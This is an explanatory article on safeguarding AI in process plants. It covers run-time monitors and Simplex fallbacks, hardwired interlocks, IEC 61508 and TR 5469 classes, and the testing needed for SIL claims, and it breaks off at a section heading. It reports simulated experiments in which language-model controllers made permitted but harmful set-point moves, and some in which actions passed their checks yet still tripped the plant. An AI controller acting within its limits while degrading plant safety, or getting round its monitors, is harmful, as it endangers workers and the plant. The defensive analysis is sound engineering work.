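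Testing before use can screen out some bad controllers. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for the stress conditions in which a trained controller starts to fail. The method then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, and the plant stays on conventional control unless the controller is approved. In simulations of a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. A controller could fail in up to 5 per cent of the agreed stress scenarios and still count as safe, which is lenient by process safety standards.

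A clamp is a fixed limit in the control system on how high a set point may go or how fast it may change. It is cheap, easy to test, and works however the AI behaves. But a clamp checks only the set point, not what else is happening in the plant. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), language models adjusted set points, each within a permitted range, on a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. In one run, a drum was leaking and the model lowered the drum's level set point. The change was within the permitted range, but it made the plant draw liquid out of the drum even faster. A safety function stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no AI intervened.

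### Safe use of AI instead of safe AI

A run-time monitor is a simple, verified component that checks an AI controller or the process and switches control to a conventional controller when limits are reached. This design is usually called the Simplex architecture, after work the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict what the AI may do without having to verify the AI itself.

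Plants mostly want AI for reasons other than safety, so Winther and Fredriksen argue for "safe use of AI", in which conventional equipment looks after safety and the plant can use a capable model without proving that it is safe. An AI that performs a safety function, by contrast, is safety-critical software and needs the same assurance as any other. Testing alone cannot provide that assurance, so engineers also need some knowledge of how the AI works inside, or some control over it. Formal verification is not practical for large neural networks, so a plant that insists on safe AI will have to choose a less capable model or heavily restrict a capable one.

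The monitor can check either the AI's output or the state of the process. A monitor that checks outputs discards any it cannot recognise as acceptable, including moves better than a conventional controller's. Winther and Fredriksen prefer to monitor the process state if the process changes slowly enough, because the AI can then act freely until the last moment at which a fallback still works.

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways of adding AI to an existing system. In the first, the plant already has a verified safety function that is independent of its control system. Engineers add the AI and a monitor beside the old control logic, and in each control cycle the monitor selects whether the AI or the old logic will control the process in the next cycle. The engineers have to show that the safety function is still adequate and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with it. The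 monitor serves only to prevent unnecessary shutdowns. Winther and Fredriksen would let the AI keep learning during operation, since the safety argument makes no assumptions about its internal workings.

In the second arrangement there is no independent safety function, and the old control logic has been keeping the process safe by itself. The plant then has to prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects when the system leaves its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
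2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old control logic fail.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first arrangement but consider the second viable for many systems, depending on how fast the process can change.

For the vessel, the second arrangement fails on the second claim. The original LOPA scenario starts when the pressure loop breaks, and the monitor would hand control back to that same broken loop. The arrangement would also need too much risk reduction. With an AI that causes 0.4 upsets a year and no SIF, the vessel would burst 500 times in a million years, so the monitor and its fallback would need an RRF of 50, five times the maximum allowed for an ordinary control system. The plant would have to build the monitor as a safety function, which is the first arrangement.

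Even in the first arrangement, LOPA limits how much risk reduction the team can claim for the monitor. If the monitor stopped nine out of ten AI-caused upsets, their rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.04 a year. But the AI and an ordinary monitor both belong to the control system, so the team could not claim much less than 0.1 a year for them. The burst frequency would then be 10 in a million per year instead of 25, exactly meeting the target.

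### The supervisory architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, describes a more elaborate version of the same idea. Myklebust and colleagues show how it might look inside a SIF, where Winther and Fredriksen would rather not put AI at all. The trained model makes a decision from the sensor readings, and that decision passes through voting and limiting logic before it reaches the valve. A supervisory component compares the model's outputs with a safe domain. It can tighten the limits or switch to a backup that does little more than bring the process to its safe state.

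In the TR 5469 version, the supervisor may be a person, conventional software or another AI. Niclas Flehmig, one of the presenters, proposes a person, supported by a separate component that checks for unusual inputs and declining performance. He also adds a component that retrains the model offline, under the supervisor's control.

A human supervisor can reasonably decide when to retrain a model or take it out of service, but cannot act in time if a SIF fails during a demand. The vessel's SIF has one minute to close the valve, and the operator needs 14 minutes to respond to an alarm. The switch to the backup therefore has to be automatic, and the plant has to verify the switching mechanism as rigorously as the rest of the SIF.

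### When a monitor may rely on the AI

Simple monitors tend to intervene too often because they have so little information. Using some of the AI's results could make a monitor more accurate, but safety standards generally forbid this. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when it might be acceptable, using self-driving cars as the example.

Bansal and colleagues' car has a learned obstacle detector, backed up by a simple laser-based one. The laser-based detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so on its own it makes the car brake for anything close. To fix this, they let it use the AI's lane detection. They allow the safety layer to use an AI result only if that result neither feeds into the AI function being guarded nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that the learned obstacle detector also relies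 on would not, because one fault could cause errors in both detectors.

The proof covers cases where the AI misses an obstacle but gets the lane right. If it gets both wrong, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let *a* be the chance that a lane error causes an accident directly, *b* the chance that an unguarded obstacle error does, and *c* the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of an accident is

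**a + bc − abc**

With all three at 0.5, the result is 0.625, compared with 0.5 when the safety layer ignored the AI and 0.75 with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

In simulated driving, the unprotected AI hit a parked obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, while the two protected versions never hit it. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the older design completed the route in 10 per cent of runs and the new one in 70 per cent. The safety layer can also send the AI details of the limit it has broken and request another plan before taking over. In a separate simulator, cars completed 29 of 39 runs this way.

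Nobody appears to have tried this on a process plant. On the vessel, a monitor might use a model that recognises start-up, provided the AI controller doesn't use the same model. That condition may be hard to meet, since an AI that runs a whole unit usually receives nearly all the plant's measurements. The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still and that sensors never fail, but stuck sensors are one of the main worries in a plant.

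### Experiments on simulated plants

In the usual experiment, a language model proposes an action and a separate check accepts or rejects it before the plant responds. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) divides these checks into symbolic ones, which apply rules, and ones that simulate the action's result.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared such checks in 20 fault scenarios. Their simulated plant had 11 safety functions that the AI could not change or bypass. With no AI, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with two of the models they tested. GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, acted only on new events.

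| Check on each action | Stops with GPT-5 nano | Stops with Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the command is valid | 9 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 7 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | 6 | 9 |

Asking a language model to review its own proposals made the results worse in both cases. The other checks helped, but their ranking is uncertain because each scenario ran only once per setup. When GPT-5 nano also acted only on new events, there were five to seven stops with each of the five checks.

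These results partly support Winther and Fredriksen. Bad actions could not switch off the safety functions, so the damage was mostly lost production. But each trip was also a demand on a safety function, and the AI caused some of those demands.

Alhazmi counted trips on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, where a check simulated most proposed actions six hours ahead. Only 3 of the 156 runs controlled by language models ended in a trip. In all three, a series of actions slowly upset the level in one vessel, although each action had passed the check. These trips came between 11 and 22 hours into the run. With the best model, removing the check did not change the number of trips. Alhazmi attributes only two vetoes to the simulation, both in a run that still tripped, but says elsewhere that no proposals were rejected in the tripped runs.

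A low trip count can also hide smaller violations. In a separate set of 192 runs, the plant tripped once under Alhazmi's simple table of alarm-response rules and three times under conventional advanced control. But it spent an average of 38.8 time steps per run outside its operating constraints under the rules, compared with 3.4 under conventional control. Alhazmi did not run the language models on this set.

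### What the monitor has to get right

A monitor needs a definition of which states are safe, and experiments show that engineers can easily get that definition wrong. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) put a check between a language model and a simulated distillation column. The check simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead and tested the result against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the column kept the last accepted set points. The check intervened 590 times in a series of 250 runs, 534 of them because the required product purity lay exactly on a safety limit. Even a well-behaved controller could not run the column at such an operating point. The check was useful because it also corrected 318 harmful proposals, but engineers would have to leave a margin between the specification and the limit.

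The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose the vessel's monitor needs a minute to notice a problem and another to hand over control, and the pressure takes three more minutes to stop rising. At the fastest rise of 0.2 bar a minute, the pressure climbs 1 bar in that time. To keep it below the 17-bar alarm, with 0.1 bar of error in each of the two sensors, the monitor must switch at

**17 − (0.2 × 5) − 0.2 = 15.8 bar**

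The AI has to stay far enough below this pressure that normal swings and sensor errors don't trigger the switch. With the same allowances as before, its highest set point falls from 16.3 to 15.1 bar. If the fallback could stop the rise within one minute of taking over, it would be 15.5 bar. A slow fallback therefore reduces the benefit the plant gets from the AI.

The language-model experiments mostly avoid this problem because Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock while the AI and the checks were working. One model running on their own hardware took an average of 405 seconds per decision with the simulation check. When a pump on the column failed, the plant stopped 414 seconds later. That left a margin of 9 seconds, and detecting the fault on a real plant would have taken longer. GPT-5 nano with rule-based checks needed only 28 seconds.

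Finally, the fallback must work from any state the AI can reach. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the AI in a Simplex system can operate only within the region from which the fallback is proven to recover. They enlarge that region for mobile robots by switching between several fallback controllers. Robots can also use stopping as a simple fallback. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a monitor achieved zero violations with a simulated car because stopping is known to be safe. A learned monitor without that guarantee reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

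Stopping everything may not make a chemical process safe. In the *OperAItor* plant, the reaction absorbs heat, so closing the feed would remove some of the cooling. The first response to high reactor pressure is therefore to stop the heating and open the vents while keeping the feed on. In four scenarios where the condenser lost most of its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a fallback that returned to normal control would not have.

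Conventional controllers must also be prepared before they take over from the AI. A PID controller adds up past errors, and if it keeps doing so while the AI moves the valve, it may slam the valve open or shut when it regains control. Engineers prevent this by resetting the controller's internal sum so that its first output matches the current valve position.

A fallback on a real machine may have several stages. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes a learning controller on a particle accelerator. If beam losses rose too high or a signal became invalid, the controller first returned to its last valid setting, with a small change to avoid repeating the problem. If that did not help, the learning controller stopped and the system waited in a safe mode until the beam current had been steady for at least 40 seconds. The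 accelerator's ordinary protection systems remained in place throughout.

### Why hardwired protection remains

The SIS backs up a monitor that fails, but most modern SISs are also programmable. A hardwired interlock has only wiring and relays between the sensor and the valve. On the vessel, for example, compressed air could hold the feed shutdown valve open against a spring. A small solenoid valve keeps the air in place as long as it receives current through the contact of a pressure switch. If the pressure gets too high, the contact opens, the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the shutdown valve.

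Loss of power has the same effect as high pressure, so the circuit fails to its safe state. Engineers can also list nearly everything that could go wrong with it:

| Failure | Effect | How staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails or a wire breaks | The valve closes | Production stops |
| Air supply fails | The valve closes | Production stops |
| Switch contact welds shut | The valve stays open at high pressure | Proof test |
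| Wires short-circuit around the switch | The valve stays open at high pressure | Proof test |
| Valve seizes | The valve stays open at high pressure | Proof test |

No one can write a comparable list for a large trained model, because the effect of its errors depends on which inputs it receives.

The circuit also has no software in common with the AI, the control system or the SIS. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the dominant common-cause concern for digital control systems. The established defence there is to use different designs, and a relay circuit is very different from a computer. A spring-loaded relief valve differs even more, since it needs no electricity. However, dirt can still plug both a pressure switch's connection and that of the AI's sensor.

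### Therac-25, Buncefield and Triton

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from firing at full strength in the wrong configuration. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. One of the faults appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly, which helps explain why testing missed it. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported that the Therac-20's software contained the same fault, but on that machine it only blew fuses. The Therac-20's years of safe operation were evidence that the software and interlocks were safe together, but it was the interlocks that had prevented overdoses from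 this fault.

A plant could make the same mistake with AI. After several years without incident, someone might propose removing an interlock because the AI never lets the pressure get high enough to trip it. But those years would provide little evidence of what happens when the AI is wrong.

In December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed with petrol while a pipeline was filling it. The level gauge had stuck, so the operators saw a steady level and the alarms that relied on the gauge stayed silent. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was inoperable. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the people who installed and used the switch did not understand this. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and destroying much of the depot. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday morning.

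Buncefield is evidence for independent protection, since everything that relied on the gauge failed together. It also shows that a simple, independent device can be useless without anyone noticing. A trained model might have detected the contradiction between a constant level reading and petrol still flowing in, but so might a simple rule comparing level and flow.

Triton was malicious software used in 2017 against a plant in Saudi Arabia. Lundteigen (2024), in *How may cybersecurity impact the design of safety instrumented systems?*, calls it the first publicly known attack on a SIS. The attackers had been inside the plant's control network for some time before they reached an engineering workstation and, from there, the safety controllers, where they could change the safety program. The attack shut the plant down, but someone who can rewrite a safety program could also make it ignore a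 real emergency.

The SIS in that plant was separate, as the standards require, but the attackers still reached it through the network. They could not have reprogrammed a relay that way. Lundteigen lists direct hardwired actuation and offline sensors among possible countermeasures. An AI server that can communicate with the SIS workstation would give attackers another route in, even if the AI worked perfectly.

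### What hardwiring costs

When a circuit fails to the safe state, it stops production even though nothing is wrong with the process. If each circuit does this once in 20 years, a plant with 100 of them will average five false trips a year. Adding a second switch, so that either can close the valve, makes the protection more reliable but doubles the false trips from switches. Requiring two out of three switches to agree avoids most of these false trips but requires more relays, wiring and testing. False trips also make the plant less safe, because shutdowns and restarts put it through unusual conditions and repeated false trips tempt people to bypass the interlock.

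The other main drawback is hidden failures. A plain switch gives no sign that its contact has welded shut, whereas a modern transmitter uses software to check itself continuously. Suppose each fails dangerously once in ten years and the transmitter's diagnostics catch 80 per cent of its failures immediately. With yearly proof tests, the switch has a PFD of 0.05 and the transmitter about 0.01.

Hardwired circuits are also inflexible. A pressure switch has one trip point, and a technician must change it on site. That is good protection against an AI or an attacker, but awkward for a process that needs different limits during start-up. Relays are also impractical for calculations that combine several measurements. For the vessel, it would be reasonable to keep the 20-bar trip in the programmable SIS, where diagnostics can reveal a failed transmitter, and to wire the manual shutdown button directly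 to the valve.

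## Could a trained model sit inside a safety function and be given a SIL?

The vessel's SIF compares one pressure reading with one trip point, and a trained model would add nothing to that. Gas leaks are harder to detect, because a fixed gas detector responds only when gas reaches it, and the wind can carry a leak past every detector on a site. A camera can cover the whole area, but no simple rule turns its picture into "leak" or "no leak", so that step would need a trained model. If that model could close the vessel's feed valve by itself, it would be part of a SIF and would have to support a SIL.

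The FL4000H flame detector, which contains a small neural network, is already certified for use up to SIL 3. But flames are easy to light on a test bench, and the network takes only a few infrared wavelengths as input. A model that must handle weather, steam and changing light is much harder to justify, and the difficulty grows with each SIL.

### What a SIL claim would have to cover

A SIL claim for the leak camera would need evidence about hardware failures, redundancy and systematic errors. The evidence about hardware failures is the easiest to get, because engineers can estimate how often cameras and processors fail, whatever software is running on them.

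Redundancy helps less than usual, because two cameras running the same model will tend to miss the same leaks. Two different models may do better. Suppose each misses one leak in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss one leak in 10,000. If the second model also misses a tenth of the leaks that the first misses, both miss one in 1,000.

Systematic error is the main obstacle. The fullest official treatment of it is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One problem is writing the specification. Engineers can specify the vessel's trip in a sentence, "close the valve above 20 bar", but "detect every leak above a certain size" doesn't define what a leak looks like in rain or behind a steam plume. The training images define that implicitly, so nobody can trace a particular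 behaviour to a particular requirement. TR 5469 offers a partial remedy from person detection, where existing standards divide the task into measurable parts that engineers can check whatever software does the detecting, such as how many pixels must return a value within a set tolerance.

Engineers can review the program that runs a trained model, including its mathematical libraries, much like any other program, but the model's behaviour depends on numbers set by training, often millions of them, and reading them one by one reveals very little. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Tests that check whether every line of code has run also lose most of their value, because a single image can run nearly all the code in a neural network.

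Retraining a model to fix one fault can create another. If engineers retrain the camera's model on more pictures of leaks in fog, its response to steam may change too. In conventional software, they can usually add a safeguard and test it separately.

The last problem is input that the model has never seen. If the pressure trip works at 19.9 and 20.1 bar, engineers can read the program to confirm that it also works at 25 bar. But a model that classifies two images correctly may still misclassify a third that lies between them. Even tiny changes to an image, including some caused by electrical noise, can alter a model's answer.

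### What the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rules out

The current edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part, includes AI in a table of design techniques. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the table marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The next entry, for software that reconfigures itself during operation, has the same rating. Neither entry has that rating at SIL 1.

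The AI entry is narrower than it looks, because Part 7 of the standard describes systems that predict and correct faults using rules derived from the specification. That sounds more like the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s than a neural network. Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification body TÜV Rheinland, argue that a model built to perform a control task is not reacting to a fault in the control system, so the objection to AI as a fault-correction method doesn't settle whether it can be used. They still expect the model's behaviour to be predictable, at least statistically.

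"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban. Lundteigen explains that it is strong advice against a technique, and that anyone who uses the technique anyway should justify it. She still concludes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, but bases this on a different table, which lists properties that safety software should have. Four of them are hard to achieve with a trained model: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems for CO2 capture*, a project description from her university, NTNU, goes further and describes both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as explicitly excluding AI.

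That seems too strong for a table entry about fault correction. Lundteigen's reading is a more convincing description of what would happen in practice. A manufacturer who brought a neural network to an assessor would have to justify departing from many recommended methods and, above SIL 1, would also have to explain why the "not recommended" rating should not rule it out. The flame detector's certificate suggests that this is possible for a small enough task. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, accepts that AI cannot follow the usual methods and calls for alternative safety arguments. It also acknowledges that engineers have not yet agreed on good practice.

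### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 replaces the yes-or-no question with two scales. The first rates how well engineers can check the technology. Under the report, the people who develop and assess each model classify it, so the examples below are only plausible classifications.

| Class | Meaning | Process example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it | A straight-line formula, fitted to plant data, that estimates tank level from two pressures |
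| II | Existing standards cover part of it, and extra methods can cover the rest | A small network that classifies an infrared signal as flame or not |
| III | No known methods give enough assurance | A language model that decides whether to shut down a unit |

A model can move up a class if engineers understand its behaviour completely. For instance, the readable rules that Amblard and colleagues' system learned might qualify for class I if someone checked every rule. One product can also contain components of different classes, such as a class II network running on class I libraries.

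The second scale concerns what the AI is used for.

| Level | Role of the AI | Process example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | The camera model closes the feed valve when it detects a leak |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model in the SIS reports that a pressure transmitter seems frozen |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | An AI tool writes trip logic that then runs in the safety controller |
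| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for engineers to review |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An AI adjusts the vessel's set point, which changes how often the SIF has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model on a separate network forecasts pump repairs from copied data |

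Engineers can use class I technology at any level under existing standards. Class II needs additional requirements at every level from A1 to C. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for class III at any of those levels, so class III can be used only at level D.

TR 5469's classification also affects AI that has no part in a safety function. In the experiments by Alhazmi and by Vyas and Mercangöz, language models adjusted set points on simulated plants. On a real plant, that would probably be class III technology at level C, because it changes the demand rate on the SIFs. A plant following TR 5469 would then have no recognised way to justify this use.

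The report also restricts learning during operation to AI at level D. This conflicts with Winther and Fredriksen's view that an AI may go on learning as long as an independent safety function protects the process. TR 5469 is only a technical report, so plants don't have to follow it. But a learning controller could raise the demand rate after the LOPA team has fixed its figure for that rate, so the restriction is sensible for a plant with little margin.

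### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes but calls them "software technology classes". BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body's notice of the 2025 draft of Part 1, gives the proposed scope. The draft applied to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It included no route for class III software, although a note allowed the SIL concept for the hardware that runs it. The draft of Part 3 was less clear because its scope, according to BSI, listed classes II and III after class I without mentioning extra conditions.

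The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, but no result is public, and IEC still lists the edition as in development. IEC's summary of changes to Part 1 suggests that the final text adds little on AI beyond a clarification of scope and references to other documents. The Part 3 summary, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), mentions a separate annex on "data driven systems". The annex may have nothing to do with machine learning, since the 2010 edition uses the term for general-purpose programs that engineers configure with data for a particular site.

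Most of the detail will therefore have to come from TS 22440, which experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing together. Work on Part 1 became an official project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. It will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that guard an AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The latest public milestone for any part is the close of voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which ISO/IEC dates to 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part yet.

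If the third edition appears in early 2027, as The 61508 Association expects, its route for class II software may therefore depend on an unfinished document. The change would affect process plants mainly through the certified devices they buy, since IEC 61511 is not due to change before 2028.

### How much testing would be enough

Nobody can determine a model's behaviour by reading its code, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing. IEC 61508 already includes probabilistic testing among its software techniques, and TR 5469 describes it as applicable to AI.

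Suppose a model's PFD is *p* and it faces *n* independent demands. The chance that it handles all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below *p*, engineers need enough demands to bring this chance down to 0.05:

**n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)**

| PFD to rule out | SIL this just reaches | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
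| 0.1 | 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Real demands are far too rare to supply these numbers. The vessel's SIF has to act about once a century, so 29 demands would take 2,900 years. A fleet of 1,000 identical vessels would produce ten demands a year and could support SIL 1 in three years, SIL 2 in 30 and SIL 3 in 300, but the owners would have to rely on an unproven function while they collected evidence. Amblard and colleagues describe the lack of real failure data as one of the major challenges in chemical process safety.

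Engineers would therefore have to stage the demands, for example by releasing gas under controlled conditions. The arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent. A thousand frames of one leak count as one demand, because fog that hides the leak in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The tests also have to match the mix of conditions in real use. If 5 per cent of real leaks happen in fog and the model misses all of them, its PFD is at least 0.05, yet a test programme without fog could record 2,995 successes in a row and appear to support SIL 3.

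Developers can also mislead themselves by testing until something passes. A model with a PFD of exactly 0.1 has a 4.7 per cent chance of handling 29 test demands without a failure. If a company tests 20 such models, each on a fresh set of 29 demands, the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent.

TR 5469 suggests checking test data against the hazard study. For the leak camera, engineers would ask whether:

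- every leak in the hazard study appears in the data
- each appears under all reasonable variations, such as rain, night and steam
- there are enough varied examples of each
- the model's answer stays the same when an image changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

Three leak locations, four kinds of weather, two light levels and three leak sizes make 72 combinations. One release for each would exceed the 29 needed for SIL 1, but would support a claim only about the average PFD across them. To show a PFD below 0.1 for each combination, the team would need 29 releases per combination, or 2,088 in total. Simulated images could replace many of these releases if someone first showed that the model responds to them as it does to real ones.

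In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why testing cannot support the highest reliability targets. For aircraft software, the limit is often around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and no test programme could come close to running that long. Running several independently written programs together does not avoid the problem. To multiply their failure probabilities, engineers would have to prove that the programs fail independently, which would also take an impractical amount of testing.

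Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a record of success justifies. Someone who starts with no firm opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give only about even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without a failure. Any much stronger claim has to rest on evidence from before the test, such as the quality of the design, which is hard to quantify.

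A test of 29 or even 299 demands is still feasible under both arguments, but they rule out SIL 4 on testing alone and make SIL 3 impractical for anything as expensive to stage as a gas leak. Littlewood and Strigini's point about earlier evidence is a particular problem for trained models. Engineers can use the specification and a code review as evidence for a conventional program, but they have much less evidence for a neural network before testing begins.

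Gathering enough service experience is no quicker for functions that act continuously. Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million failure-free hours (about 340 years) for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure corresponds to the strict end of that level. The lenient end would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years. For hardware, the certifier exida suggests 30 million hours in at least ten different applications before a device counts as proven in use. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate this, and warns that a software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the record.

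### Charging the model's errors to the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe propose giving the model part of the PFD limit that normally covers only random hardware failures. For SIL 1, where the PFD must stay below 0.1, they allow 0.05 for hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. Of the algorithm's share, 0.025 covers wrong classifications and 0.025 covers the chance that the developers misjudged the error rate because they had too little data.

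Their example sorts objects into two groups using a single measurement. The same method can set the threshold for a simple leak signal. Suppose test leaks give an average signal of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the readings follow a normal distribution. If those figures were exact, a threshold of 6.1 would miss 2.5 per cent of leaks. Because they come from a limited number of tests, the method replaces the average and the standard deviation with pessimistic values, each with a 1.25 per cent chance of not being pessimistic enough. The last column assumes that readings without a leak average zero, also with a standard deviation of 2.

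| Test leaks | Assumed average | Assumed standard deviation | Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 35 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 6.1 | 1 |

A plant with few test leaks can still meet the budget, but only by setting the threshold so low that false alarms become frequent.

This calculation depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, and Braband and Schäbe stress that engineers cannot assume they know it in real applications. A camera model has no such formula, but engineers could test it as a black box, using the arithmetic above. Showing that the model stays within half the PFD limit would take 59 demands without failure for SIL 1, 598 for SIL 2 and 5,990 for SIL 3.

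A more basic objection is that a fixed model's errors behave like systematic faults. Hardware fails at random, but the model normally makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input. Braband and Schäbe can reasonably reply that real leaks vary at random, so the share that the model misses is still a meaningful probability. But that share changes with conditions, and a budget based on clear weather would be wrong in a foggy winter.

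NTNU calls Braband and Schäbe's treatment preliminary and "not very thorough", but TR 5469 describes much the same assessment, in which engineers analyse the model and then treat it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. Braband and Schäbe end with an open challenge to build a classifier that separates two groups of points on a flat surface, without knowing what produced them, and to justify its safety under a recognised standard. If nobody can do that with only two measurements per point, they see little hope for at least some kinds of AI in safety functions.

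### How high each argument reaches

The best case for allowing a model is a hazard that conventional sensors often miss. Suppose that in four leaks out of ten the gas never reaches a fixed detector. However reliable the detectors are, the function's PFD cannot be better than 0.4, which is too poor for any SIL. Suppose a camera model is added that misses two leaks in ten. If its misses are independent of the detectors' misses, both fail in 8 per cent of leaks, and the PFD of 0.08 is just inside SIL 1 before counting failures of the logic and valve. If the detectors also miss half the leaks that the camera misses, the PFD is 0.1 and the function just fails to reach SIL 1, although it would still stop far more leaks than it would with the detectors alone.

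This argument supports SIL 1 at most, because it relies on a mediocre model being better than nothing. NTNU makes a broader case for AI that warns of a drift towards danger or predicts how an emergency will escalate, and expects some of these features to belong in the SIS. It gives no error rates for them, so its case does not yet support any particular SIL.

Supporters can also point out that engineers doubted programmable controllers at first but accepted them once the industry had developed suitable methods. The same could happen with trained models. However, engineers can check a conventional program against an explicit specification, and the industry has not yet agreed on a substitute for models that learn from data.

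Typical error rates are a weaker objection to giving a model a SIL than they first appear. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) puts the error rate of common classification models at between one in ten and one in 1,000, compared with at most one in 10,000 for SIL 4. That range is above the SIL 4 limit but matches the PFDs of SIL 1 and SIL 2, the levels most process plants use. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent falls short of what railway safety functions need, but accuracy measures errors per decision and the railway limits are dangerous failures per hour, so the two are not directly comparable. Accuracy also counts false alarms as errors along with missed leaks, but only missed leaks count towards the PFD.

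A stronger objection, which applies at every SIL, is that a trained model has no specification and its code can't be meaningfully reviewed. At SIL 1, a few dozen varied tests and a documented development process might be enough to overcome this for a narrow model with a well-defined task. SIL 2 would take several hundred staged demands and a justification for using a technique that the current edition advises against. Staging that many demands is conceivable for flames but expensive for gas leaks. At SIL 3, even thousands of tests would leave doubt about whether they represented real conditions. For a hazard like the vessel's overpressure, which a simple transmitter detects well, a trained model is hard to justify at any SIL.

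A plant can also use the leak camera without claiming a SIL for it. The fixed detectors and other safeguards would have to meet the risk target by themselves, and the camera would be an additional way to close the valve. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly adds risk reduction, provided its failure is not critical to meeting the target. The camera could prevent accidents from its first day in service while the plant recorded its misses and false alarms. Engineers would still have to prove that a fault in the camera could not stop the fixed detectors from closing the valve.

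## Can AI take over HAZOP, FMEA or LOPA?

Language models can now draft the HAZOP, the LOPA and the other studies that engineers use to design a plant's safeguards. An error in one of these studies could weaken every safeguard based on it, including the limits on the plant's AI.

A plant could use a model to prepare a study for the team, to look for gaps after the team has finished, or to do the study instead of the team. Most published work is about preparation, including some papers whose titles suggest a larger role for the model.

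### Preparing and checking a study

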